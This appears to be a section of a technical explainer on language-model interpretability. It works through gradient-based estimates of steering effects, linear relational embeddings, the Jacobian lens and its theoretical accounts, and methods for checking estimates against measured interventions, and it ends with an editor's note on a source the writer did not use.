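This calculation assumes that the text stays the same, which stops being true once steering changes a word the model writes. If F is the summed log-probability of a response fixed in advance, one backward pass covers all of its tokens.

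### Worked example: a probability

Suppose that a model has to choose between two tokens. The target's logit starts 3 below its rival's, and each unit of α raises it by 1 relative to the rival. With two tokens, softmax reduces to σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the target's probability is

p(α) = σ(−3 + α).

Without a push, p = σ(−3) = 0.047. The derivative of σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so the slope at α = 0 is 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.045, and the first-order estimate of the probability is 0.047 + 0.045α.

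The user could also calculate the gradient of the log-probability, log p, or of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the resulting estimate back into a probability. The table shows the predicted probability for each choice, calculated from unrounded values.

| α | True probability | Estimate from the probability | Estimate from the log-probability | Estimate from the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
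| 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.183 | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.318 | 14.4 | 0.953 |

The estimate from the probability is too low because the curve starts out nearly flat. Its slope reaches 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely, more than five times the starting slope. The estimate stays too low until about α = 21, after which it exceeds 1 and can't be a probability.

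The estimate from the log-probability errs in the opposite direction. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which starts at 0.953 and falls towards zero as the token becomes more likely. The probability implied by this estimate exceeds 1 from about α = 3.2. The log-odds are −3 + α by construction, so the first-order estimate from the log-odds is exact at every strength.

The flat start is a bigger problem for a rarer token. If the log-odds begin at −10 and α = 10, the estimate from the probability is 0.0005, while the true probability is 0.5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives the general warning that a first-order score is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero at the starting activation.

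For a real model, it therefore makes sense to estimate the change in a logit difference and then apply σ. This gives the probability of one token relative to one competing token, and it removes the error from softmax but not any error from earlier layers. With more than two tokens, the log-odds of the target against all the others can curve even if every logit changes linearly with the push, because the push also changes which of the others is the closest competitor.

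### Worked example: normalisation

Most current models rescale the activation before each block reads it, and again before the unembedding. In a simplified version, the model divides the activation by its length. Take h = (1, 0) and push it along v = (0, 1). The activation becomes (1, α), its length becomes √(1 + α²), and after rescaling its second coordinate is

α/√(1 + α²).

The slope of this expression at α = 0 is 1, so the first-order estimate is α. At α = 1, the estimate is 1 and the true value is 0.71. At α = 3, the estimate is 3 and the true value is 0.95. The true value never reaches 1, however large α is.

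The first coordinate changes too. It equals 1/√(1 + α²), whose slope at α = 0 is zero, so the first-order estimate leaves it at 1. Its actual value falls to 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.32 at α = 3. If later layers use this coordinate to track the topic, for example, a large push along v weakens that information, and the first-order estimate doesn't include this effect.

The error depends on the size of the push relative to the activation. If h starts at (10, 0) instead, the estimate at α = 3 is 0.3 and the true value is 0.287. The earlier gap, an estimate of 1 against a true value of 0.71, now appears at α = 10. This is another reason to scale each push by the length of h.

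Some calculations treat the divisor as a constant, as Murphy and Brostow do for the final normalisation in their formula for how a push shifts each word's logit. In the example above, this makes no difference to the slope, because a small push at right angles to h barely changes its length. But a push along h turns (1, 0) into (1 + α, 0), and rescaling turns that back into (1, 0), so the true effect and the ordinary first-order estimate are both zero. With a constant divisor, the estimated change in the first coordinate is α.

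### Linear relational embeddings

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used a first-order expansion to describe how a model recalls facts. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the subject, "Miles Davis", to the object, "trumpet". The researchers took s to be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer and o to be the final-layer activation that produces the next token. They wrote F for everything that the model computes in between, so that o = F(s). Around one subject s₀, the expansion is

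F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b,

where W is the Jacobian at s₀ and b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. The push here is s − s₀, the difference between two subjects. If the approximation holds across a relation, one matrix and one vector can stand in for many layers whenever the model recalls a fact of that kind.

For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects, then applied the result to other subjects. They named it a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a scheme from about 2000. Its faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it gives the same next token as the full model.

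The estimated changes were too small. The actual change between two subjects was 2.5 times as large as estimated for the sport a person plays and 4.2 times as large for a country's capital. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying W by a constant β. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59.

The researchers warn that, because of normalisation, an expansion can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. However, the normalisation example above gives estimates that are too large rather than too small, so the probability example is a closer match. Its slope is 0.045 at both α = 0 and α = 6, but the average slope between them is 0.151, 3.3 times as much. Jacobians calculated at the subjects would underestimate the change in the same way if F is steeper between subjects than at them. Rohweder and colleagues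 add that the size matters for the predicted word because the average of F over the reference subjects is the same whichever subject the user asks about. Without a larger β, this average dominates, and the LRE returns much the same object every time.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, and in 48% of them the LRE recovered the object for a majority of subjects. The results in GPT-J varied widely:

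- For the superlative of an adjective, faithfulness was 92–93%, depending on the wording of the prompt.
- For a country's capital it was 84–87%, and for an athlete's sport 78–81%.
- For a person's occupation it was 41–46%.
- For a company's CEO it was at most 6%, although the model itself named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly.

The relations that failed most clearly had names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that these sets of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

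Simpler linear methods, such as adding a constant vector to s or fitting a linear regression to the same number of examples, did worse than the LRE. Applying the LRE to the subject's initial embedding also did worse, which suggests that the early layers first have to add information about the subject.

The researchers also ran the expansion backwards to obtain a push. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final activation o′ for a guitarist and calculated

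Δs = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest singular values of W. They then added Δs to s and let the model finish. With the best layer and number of singular values for each relation, these edits produced the intended object 81% of the time on average. For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the LRE predicted the model's ordinary answer. An expansion can therefore supply a useful push even where it is a poor model of the full computation.

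### What later work found about relations

The failures led Hernandez and colleagues to conclude that models recall some relations in a nonlinear way. Later results weaken that inference. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's answers about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.90 for tense and truthfulness. The LRE came close to the probe only on truthfulness. It was also slow, at about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, while testing the probe on all layers took about 40. (The probe learned from thousands of sentences and the LRE from a handful, and the two methods needed different prompts, so this is not a comparison on equal terms.)

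*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly trained linear maps on more data per relation. It found that subjects' activations linearly encode the output embeddings of the answers. Earlier work, which used Jacobians from a few examples, had reported no such encoding. The probability example shows how both findings can be true. A line fitted to the whole curve between α = 0 and α = 6 follows it far better than the tangent at α = 0. A poor LRE may therefore mean that the local slopes are unrepresentative, even though a good linear map exists.

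Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained a linear map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the maps, for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree, could be swapped for one another with faithfulness of around 0.65 in any combination. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than specific relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that, for changes in word form, the average Jacobian without b did nearly as well as the full LRE.

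There are two main proposals for why some relations fit better than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference comes from the training data. Across 25 factual relations, the success of LRE-based edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and object appeared together in that data. Success averaged above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held even early in training. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

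Rohweder and colleagues suggest instead that faithfulness depends on what the subject evokes in the model. On OLMo-3-7B, the LRE was faithful for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To predict such differences, they placed each subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for", calculated averaged Jacobians on that prompt, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. This score uses no information about the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness across 28 relations was 0.74, compared with 0.46 for how often subject and object appeared together. They infer that an LRE works when the subject already evokes the answer, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

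Their score works poorly for relations with very few or very many possible answers. The LRE does well on the gender of a first name, which has only two possible answers, even though no name is "known for" its gender. It does badly on parents' names, where almost every answer is unique. The measure of success is also a problem, because these studies usually check only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE could match it without identifying the institution.

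Rohweder and colleagues also separated the two parts of the LRE for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete LRE for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 countries. Combining its constant part, b, with the subject-dependent part, βWs, from the LRE for largest cities also gave 12 correct capitals. The constant part alone gave none. In these relations, the constant seems to determine whether the model answers with a capital or a largest city, while the Jacobian term, βWs, seems to supply the information about the country.

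## Averaging gradients over many texts with the Jacobian lens

A gradient calculated on one text describes how the model uses a direction in that text, and may differ on another. Linear relational embeddings average the Jacobian over several subjects, but only for one relation at a time. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it over a broad sample of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also argue that these directions play a role similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, but the method doesn't depend on that claim.

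### From many Jacobians to one direction per token

Earlier sections used the Jacobian of the logits, which has one row per vocabulary token. The J-lens uses a smaller matrix that stops just before the unembedding. For a text, a layer ℓ, a source position t and a position t′ at or after it, this matrix is

K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

It has d rows and d columns, and it describes how a small change to the activation at position t shifts the final-layer vector at position t′. The method then has three steps:

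1. Calculate K for the source positions in a text and for all positions from each source onwards.
2. Average K over both kinds of position and over 1,000 prompts. The result is a single matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. Multiply the transpose of J_ℓ by the unembedding vector γ(y) of each token y. The result, v_y = J_ℓᵀγ(y), is the token's J-lens vector.

The dot product v_y·δ estimates how much adding a small vector δ at layer ℓ raises the logit of y, averaged over texts and over present and later positions (ignoring the final normalisation). The user can also steer the model with v_y by adding αv_y to h.

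Suppose h has two entries and the gradient of the logit of "cat" is (1, 2) in one text and (1, −2) in another. The average gradient is (1, 0). A push along the first entry raises the logit by 1 in both texts, so the average keeps that effect. A push along the second entry raises the logit by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 2 in the second, so the effects cancel in the average.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer that reproduces the method on an open model, describes the aim of averaging as keeping directions that make a concept available in general and discarding those that only affect one continuation. The averaged direction has a weaker effect on any single text than that text's own gradient does. In the first text, a push of length 1 raises the logit by 2.24 along the text's own gradient and by 1 along the averaged direction.

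The Jacobian lens also averages over later positions, because a topic may influence a word several sentences later without changing the next token. A gradient taken only at the next token would miss that influence.

Building the matrix takes much more compute than using it. With 4,096 entries per activation, each prompt needs 4,096 backward passes, or about four million for 1,000 prompts. The same passes produce the matrices for all layers, and the user can then apply them to any text, token or push.

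Researchers have since used slightly different averages. Murphy and Brostow sum over later positions instead of averaging, and use 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens for most of their models. If every pair of positions has equal weight, summing changes only the length of the vectors. For a 128-token text, the sum is 64.5 times the average, so a user who mixes the two conventions will get the predicted size badly wrong. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts the average at the next position, which leaves out the effect on the current one.

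### Reading an activation and exchanging two concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also use J_ℓ to read what an activation contains. They multiply the whole activation by the matrix and pass the result through the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors. The output is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

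The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the normalisation and unembedding directly to h. This assumes that the remaining layers add nothing and that all layers use the same coordinates, which is reasonable near the output, where little computation remains, but less accurate in earlier layers.

*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" took over at layer 25. This single prompt with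 a known answer illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often the J-lens does better.

A readable list of words also doesn't show that the model uses those directions. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in the activation. They took two J-lens vectors, such as those for "spider" and "ant", calculated how much of each the activation contained, and swapped the two amounts. They left everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged.

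A pseudoinverse finds how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains by solving for both amounts jointly. Dot products don't generally give the right amounts, because J-lens vectors are generally not at right angles. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation h contains 3 of the first and 1 of the second, so h = (3.6, 0.8). The dot products are 3.6 and 2.8, which overstate both amounts, while the pseudoinverse recovers 3 and 1. Swapping the amounts gives an activation with 1 of the first vector and 3 of the second, which is (2.8, 2.4).

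On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. A larger experiment tested whether the same swap works for several questions. For instance, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" on prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent, and counted a success when the model answered correctly for China. According to *J-Space*, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%).

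These results are good evidence that the directions affect the computation, since the swap changed answers the researchers had not written into the vectors. They are weaker evidence for the linear approximation. A swap can change the activation a great deal, and the experiment checked only which answer came first, not whether the logits moved by the predicted amount. (Murphy and Brostow compare predicted and measured shifts when steering with these vectors, which the next section covers.)

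*J-Space* lists several weaknesses of the method. The most important for steering is that each direction belongs to one token. A concept such as "prompt engineering" or "force majeure" usually spans several tokens, so it has no single direction, and adding the vectors of its parts may not give the right one. A word with two meanings has only one vector, and variants of a word in different languages have several overlapping ones. The method can also miss anything the model represents in a form unrelated to what it might write. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are usually noise.

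### Predicting a push and reading a whole activation

The J-lens involves two different uses of the same matrix, and only one of them follows directly from the first-order estimate.

The first is to predict the effect of a small push. On each text, the estimate is Kδ. Because matrix multiplication is linear, averaging Kδ over texts gives the same result as averaging K first and then multiplying by δ, so J_ℓδ is exactly the average of the per-text estimates. For a small enough push, it is also close to the average measured effect. It may still be wrong for every text, as with the push that changed the logit of "cat" by 2 in one text and −2 in the other.

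The second use is the readout, which multiplies J_ℓ by the entire activation h rather than by a small change to it. A first-order expansion in the whole activation gives Jh plus a constant. The readout drops this constant, which the linear relational embedding kept as b.

Dropping the constant can change which word comes first. Suppose an activation has a single entry, h, and the model gives "spider" a score of h and "the" a score of 0.2h + 5. At h = 3, the scores are 3 and 5.6, so "the" comes first. Without the constant, the score of "the" falls to 0.6 and "spider" comes first. This may help someone looking for concepts, because it removes a preference for "the" that doesn't depend on the activation. But the readout then no longer approximates what the model would write.

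Averaging adds another problem because each text's local expansion has its own reference point and constant, while the J-lens applies one averaged Jacobian to all texts. Even if each expansion is accurate near its own text, we need a separate argument for why applying the averaged Jacobian to a whole activation from a new text should be informative.

### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer such an argument. They start from a different problem, which is to find the matrix W and constant b that best predict the final-layer vectors from h over all texts. Let y be the average of the final-layer vectors at the present and later positions. The values of W and b that minimise the average squared error are

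W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹ and b* = E[y] − W*E[h].

This is ordinary linear regression. It needs no derivatives, and it is accurate on average over the activations the model produces, rather than near one of them.

The connection to the J-lens comes from Stein's lemma, a result in statistics. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the function is reasonably well behaved, the average of its Jacobian equals the regression slope:

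E[J(h)] = W*.

The proof uses integration by parts to turn an average of derivatives into one that depends only on the function's values and the shape of the distribution. For a Gaussian, the second average is the formula for W*. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses the same identity for a different purpose, and "Stein residual" is its name for the term that appears when the activations are not Gaussian.

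As a one-dimensional example of the lemma, let f(h) = h², and let h be Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The derivative is 2h, so its average is 4. The regression slope is also 4, and the constant b* is −3.

| h | True value, h² | Average slope only, 4h | Full regression line, 4h − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The full line stays within 1 of the true value at these points, although the function is curved, while the slope alone is off by at least 3. The least-squares argument therefore justifies the matrix in the J-lens, but not the readout as Gurnee and colleagues define it, because the readout omits the constant b*. The argument would justify comparing two activations, since the constant cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

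Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are not Gaussian, citing earlier studies that found heavy-tailed features and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers can make the average slope very different from the regression slope. Suppose that h is close to 0 in 99% of texts and close to 100 in the other 1%, and that f rises from 0 with a slope of 1 near h = 0 but levels off at 1 well before h = 100. The derivative is about 1 in nearly every text, so the average slope is about 0.99. The regression line must pass near 0 at h = 0 and near 1 at h = 100, so its slope is about 0.01.

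In this example, the average slope is the right one for predicting the effect of a small push in an ordinary text, but the regression slope is the right summary of the function over its whole range. The objection therefore applies only to using the J-lens as such a summary, which the least-squares account was supposed to justify.

Yan and colleagues had already considered this problem in the paper that Ostrow and colleagues criticise. They derive the exact difference between the two slopes:

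W* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ],

where r(h) measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at h. The difference is zero if the distribution is Gaussian. It is also zero if f is exactly linear, whatever the distribution, because the slope is then the same everywhere. So non-Gaussian activations only matter in combination with curvature, and the dispute comes down to how large the difference is in a real model.

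Yan and colleagues report that, on Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from the non-Gaussian distribution both shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output. They suggest that this is why the J-lens fails in early layers, and say that their measured total error agrees with their theory. However, their formula for the total adds the squared size of the difference between the slopes to the squared prediction error, and these have the same units only if the activations are scaled to unit variance. In general, a difference in slope matters more along directions in which the activations vary more, so the formula should weight it by the activations' covariance.

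### Which positions contribute to the average

Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of K for each pair of positions to see which pairs dominate the average. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, increasingly so in later layers. In some of these pairs, the target was the source position itself or close to it. The others involved a single position that influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

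They then rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs only, using the same 200 texts each time, and tested it with two scores on six kinds of task, including multi-step questions, poetry and text with typos. The first score counts the layer and position combinations at which an expected intermediate concept, such as "spider", ranks in the top ten tokens. The second counts the consecutive layers, starting from the output and working back, at which the correct next token ranks first.

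| Pairs of positions in the average | Intermediate concepts found | Layers with the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Present position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping only the largest 10 or 20% of pairs let the lens find about 18% more intermediate concepts on average. The gain was large for multilingual prompts, where the count rose from 40.07 to 48.40 with the largest 20%, but the filtered versions did slightly worse than the original on multi-step questions.

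Yan and colleagues expected the present position to carry mostly the next token and the later positions to carry mostly the concepts. The last two rows only partly support this. Removing the present position reduced the next-token score by a third, but it also reduced the number of concepts found. The present position alone yielded almost as many concepts as the full average. The researchers conclude that the two functions are more closely linked than their plots had suggested, and describe the work as in progress.

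The filtering results also don't fit well with the least-squares account. If the J-lens worked because the average over all positions is close to the best linear fit, discarding 80% of the pairs should make it worse, yet its score for finding concepts improved. Finding concepts better is evidently not the same as predicting the final-layer vectors better, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Why an average Jacobian may resemble none of its members

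Ostrow and colleagues take a different approach. Rather than ask what the averaged matrix approximates, they ask which directions survive the averaging.

Ostrow and colleagues warn that the average of many matrices can behave unlike any of them. Suppose that the Jacobian in one text multiplies the first entry of a push by 1 and the second by 0.1, and that the Jacobian in another text does the reverse. Each Jacobian is ten times more sensitive to one entry than to the other, but their average multiplies both by 0.55. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions), but the average stretches all directions equally.

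To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers calculated 768 Jacobians for each of four open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, using 96 texts from 16 datasets, including news, code, poems and contract clauses. Each Jacobian ran from the middle of the model to its last block and described the effect one token ahead. When they plotted the leading singular values and singular vectors in two dimensions, the average deviated from the individual matrices in all four models. The plots show that the average is atypical, but they don't measure how much accuracy a user loses by steering with it.

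### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

For a push v of length 1, the averaged response is J_ℓv. Ostrow and colleagues split its length into three factors:

- **Magnitude** is the average length of the response Kv, over all texts and later positions.
- **Lag coherence** measures whether the response stays the same across later positions. For each text, average the responses over those positions and take the length of the result. Lag coherence is the mean of these lengths, divided by the magnitude.
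- **Context coherence** measures whether the response is the same in different texts. It is the length of the average over all texts, divided by the mean length of the averages for each text.

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so

length of J_ℓv = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Each equals 1 if all the responses it compares point the same way, and falls as they cancel each other out. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model and any set of texts.

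The table works out the context coherence for two texts, with the response in each already averaged over positions.

| Response in text A | Response in text B | Average response | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

In the second row, each response has length 1 and their average has length √0.5, or about 0.71. In the third row, the push has a full-sized effect in both texts, but the J-lens gives an effect of zero. In the fourth row, the responses point in opposite directions, but the context coherence is still 0.5 because the smaller response cancels only part of the larger one.

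Two responses with nothing in common can have a context coherence as high as 0.71. For n texts whose responses have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, the context coherence is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two texts, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. Values are therefore only comparable between samples of a similar size, and a value from a handful of texts needs checking against what unrelated responses would give.

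To illustrate all three factors, suppose a push produces the responses (2, 0) and (0, 2) at the next two positions of text A, and (2, 0) and (0, −2) at the next two positions of text B. Every response has length 2, so the magnitude is 2. The averages within the texts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with length 1.41, so the lag coherence is 0.71. The average over both texts is (1, 0), with length 1, so the context coherence is also 0.71. The product of the three factors is 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 1, which matches the length of the overall average. The J-lens thus gives half of the typical effect, because averaging cancels the part that changes with position and text.

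The top singular vector of J_ℓ is the push of length 1 with the largest product of the three factors, so its effect has to be both strong and consistent. A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the singular vectors of J_ℓ. The weight of each is its singular value times the overlap between the direction of its average effect on the final layer and the token's unembedding vector.

The context coherence of a push therefore does not determine how consistently it affects a particular word. With the earlier responses (1, 0) and (0, 1), the push raises the logit of a token with the unembedding vector (1, 1) by 1 in both texts. For a token with the unembedding vector (1, −1), it raises the logit by 1 in the first text and lowers it by 1 in the second. Anyone steering towards one word should compare the change in that word's logit across texts, as well as the context coherence of the whole response.

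None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction that dominates the J-lens can account for almost all of the variance in the activations or almost none. They connect this with a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that sparse combinations of J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of that variance. This is also partly why a J-lens vector can differ from a difference of means, which depends on where the activations lie.

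The Jacobian lens favours steady responses because it gives all later positions the same weight. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses with different weightings, which they call ω-J-lenses. At one extreme, the weights alternate between −1 and +1, so a response that reverses at every token adds up instead of cancelling as it would in the ordinary average. They suggest that such a lens could pick out syntax, which changes from word to word, while the ordinary one favours the topic of a document. They have tested the idea only on an artificial task, in one training run.

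### Tests on a small transformer

To test whether the three factors predict what the J-lens finds, Ostrow and colleagues used a task in which they could adjust each factor separately. They generated sequences from three hidden variables, each of which moved around a ring of either two or eight states. Some tokens revealed the current states and the others revealed nothing, so predicting well required storing the last revealed states and computing how they had changed since.

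The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, which updates the probability of each state after every token. The researchers derived the filter's three factors exactly. They then trained two-layer transformers with 128-entry activations on the same sequences and checked whether the J-lens ranked the hidden variables in the order the filter predicted.

The test of magnitude varied the probability that a state would persist at each step instead of jumping to a random one, using values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The J-lens ranked the most persistent variable first in every training run, as predicted.

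The lag coherence test used three variables that differed in how fast they moved around a ring of eight states. One stood still, one moved two states per token, and one moved four, which put it on the opposite side of the ring each time. The J-lens ranked the stationary variable first and the fastest one last in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second.

To vary context coherence, the researchers added a key to the preceding token that determined whether the next state appeared as itself or as its opposite, so the same token could mean opposite things in different contexts. If the key reverses the state in 12.5% of cases, the responses are +1 in 87.5% of cases and −1 in the rest. Their average, 0.75, is the filter's context coherence. The researchers compared variables with context coherences of 0, 0.75 and 1, and again found the predicted order.

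The predictions were less accurate in this last test. In the transformers, context coherence was much higher than the predicted 0 for one variable and lower than predicted for the other two. Several of the leading J-lens directions also corresponded to things other than these variables, mainly the key and whether the current token revealed the states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn representations that depend less on context than the task requires. If so, J-lens directions would be more consistent across texts than we would expect from the task alone, but the evidence for this is one variable in a small model.

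A final test checked the theory's numerical prediction of the persistence at which a stationary variable and a moving one should swap places in the ranking. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter but off by up to about 0.07 for the transformer, in opposite directions at the two layers.

Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory only on toy models, with a task that was easy to learn and factors that were easy to adjust. In a large language model, nobody sets the coherence of a concept in advance, so a user has to estimate it by calculating how the model responds to the same push in many texts.

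---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not use page S3 (the original J-lens paper). The researcher's note says a tool refused that paper as "not to be used" and said not to look for it at another address, and the request for confirmation has no answer. The account of the method rests on your brief and on S2, S4, S5 and S6. As a result, the section lacks the paper's own tests of corpus size, frozen attention and present-only effects, and takes the swap results and limits from S6. If you confirm that S3 may be used, these can be added.*

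## Checking the estimate against the actual intervention

Running the model with the steering vector added shows whether a first-order estimate is correct. A sample of texts and steering strengths is enough for this check. For one vector, 20 texts and 10 strengths, computing the estimates takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, and measuring the actual effects takes another 200 forward passes.

### A check to run

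Start by confirming that the code calculates the gradient correctly. On one text, push the activation by a tiny amount ε in each direction along v and calculate

[F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε.

The measured slope should be close to g·v. Using steps in both directions cancels the curvature term. For a logit that changes by 0.8α − 0.05α², a single step of α = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.795, while steps of ±0.1 give exactly 0.8.

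If ε is too small, rounding can distort the comparison. *JLence*, an unofficial reproduction of the J-lens on a Mac, reports errors of 0.5–2.1% in this comparison for four Qwen and Gemma models. On the largest, Gemma-2-9B, the error was 0.5% at ε = 0.1 but rose to 7% at ε = 0.01 and 33% at ε = 0.001. Standard 32-bit numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so if F is that large and the two runs should differ by 0.002, rounding can distort much of the difference. It therefore helps to try several values of ε and look for a range where the result barely changes, and to use higher precision. Murphy and Brostow ran the same kind of check on video classifiers in 64-bit arithmetic and found an error of at most about 0.004%.

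If no value of ε gives agreement, the code is probably wrong. It may take the gradient at a different point from where it adds v. The check can also catch bugs in the underlying software, such as a known one on Macs that silently produces a Jacobian of zeros.

Next, measure larger pushes on held-out texts, meaning texts that played no part in building v or choosing the layer. The strengths might run from 1% of the typical length of h up to its full length, with both signs. For each text and strength, plot the estimate α(g·v) on the horizontal axis and the measured effect on the vertical axis:

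- Points on the diagonal are accurate predictions.
- Points on a steeper or flatter line through the origin are wrong by a constant factor, which the user can correct.
- Points that level off show an effect that has stopped growing while the estimate continues to rise.
- Points in the upper left or lower right quarter have the wrong sign.

Joining the points for each text shows whether a few texts cause most of the failures. The error usually grows with α, so the plot also gives the largest α at which the error stays within a chosen tolerance.

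The last check is to repeat the sweep with random vectors of the same length as v, at the same layer and positions. If they change the target as much as v does, the effect has little to do with the concept. With 20 random vectors, a v that was no different from them would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time.

Comparison with a random vector is an easy test to pass, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient. If the vector has 4,096 entries, its first-order effect is typically 1/64 that of an equally long vector along the gradient. A vector for an unrelated concept provides a harder test. The small effects of random vectors also make their relative errors unstable, so absolute errors are better for comparison.

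### What each score shows and hides

Relative error is the gap between the estimate and the measured effect, divided by a reference value. Suppose an estimate is 0.8, the measured effect is 0.4, and the measured effects of all candidate pushes have a range of 10. The gap of 0.4 is 100% of the measured effect, 50% of the estimate and 4% of the range. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Zhang and Wang, divides by the range. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, divides the sum of all errors by the sum of all measured effects, so the two papers' percentages can't be compared directly. Dividing each gap by its own measured effect is more intuitive, but the result becomes very large when that effect is close to zero.

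Sign agreement is the share of cases in which the estimate and the measured effect have the same sign. It doesn't measure how close they are in size. It also needs a baseline, because if 90% of the measured effects are positive, a rule that always predicts an increase scores 90%.

Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the pushes, ignoring the sizes of their effects. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the estimated and actual ranks. Kendall's version is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a value of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

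Recovery of the largest effects is the fraction of the k pushes with the largest measured effects that are also among the k pushes with the largest estimates. It is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it doesn't measure anything outside the top k, and a single missed push may be the most important one.

In this constructed example, the ranking is perfect and the sizes are badly wrong.

| Push | Estimated change in logit | Measured change | Rank in both | Error relative to measured change |
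|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2 | 80% |
| C | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3 | 50% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 100% |
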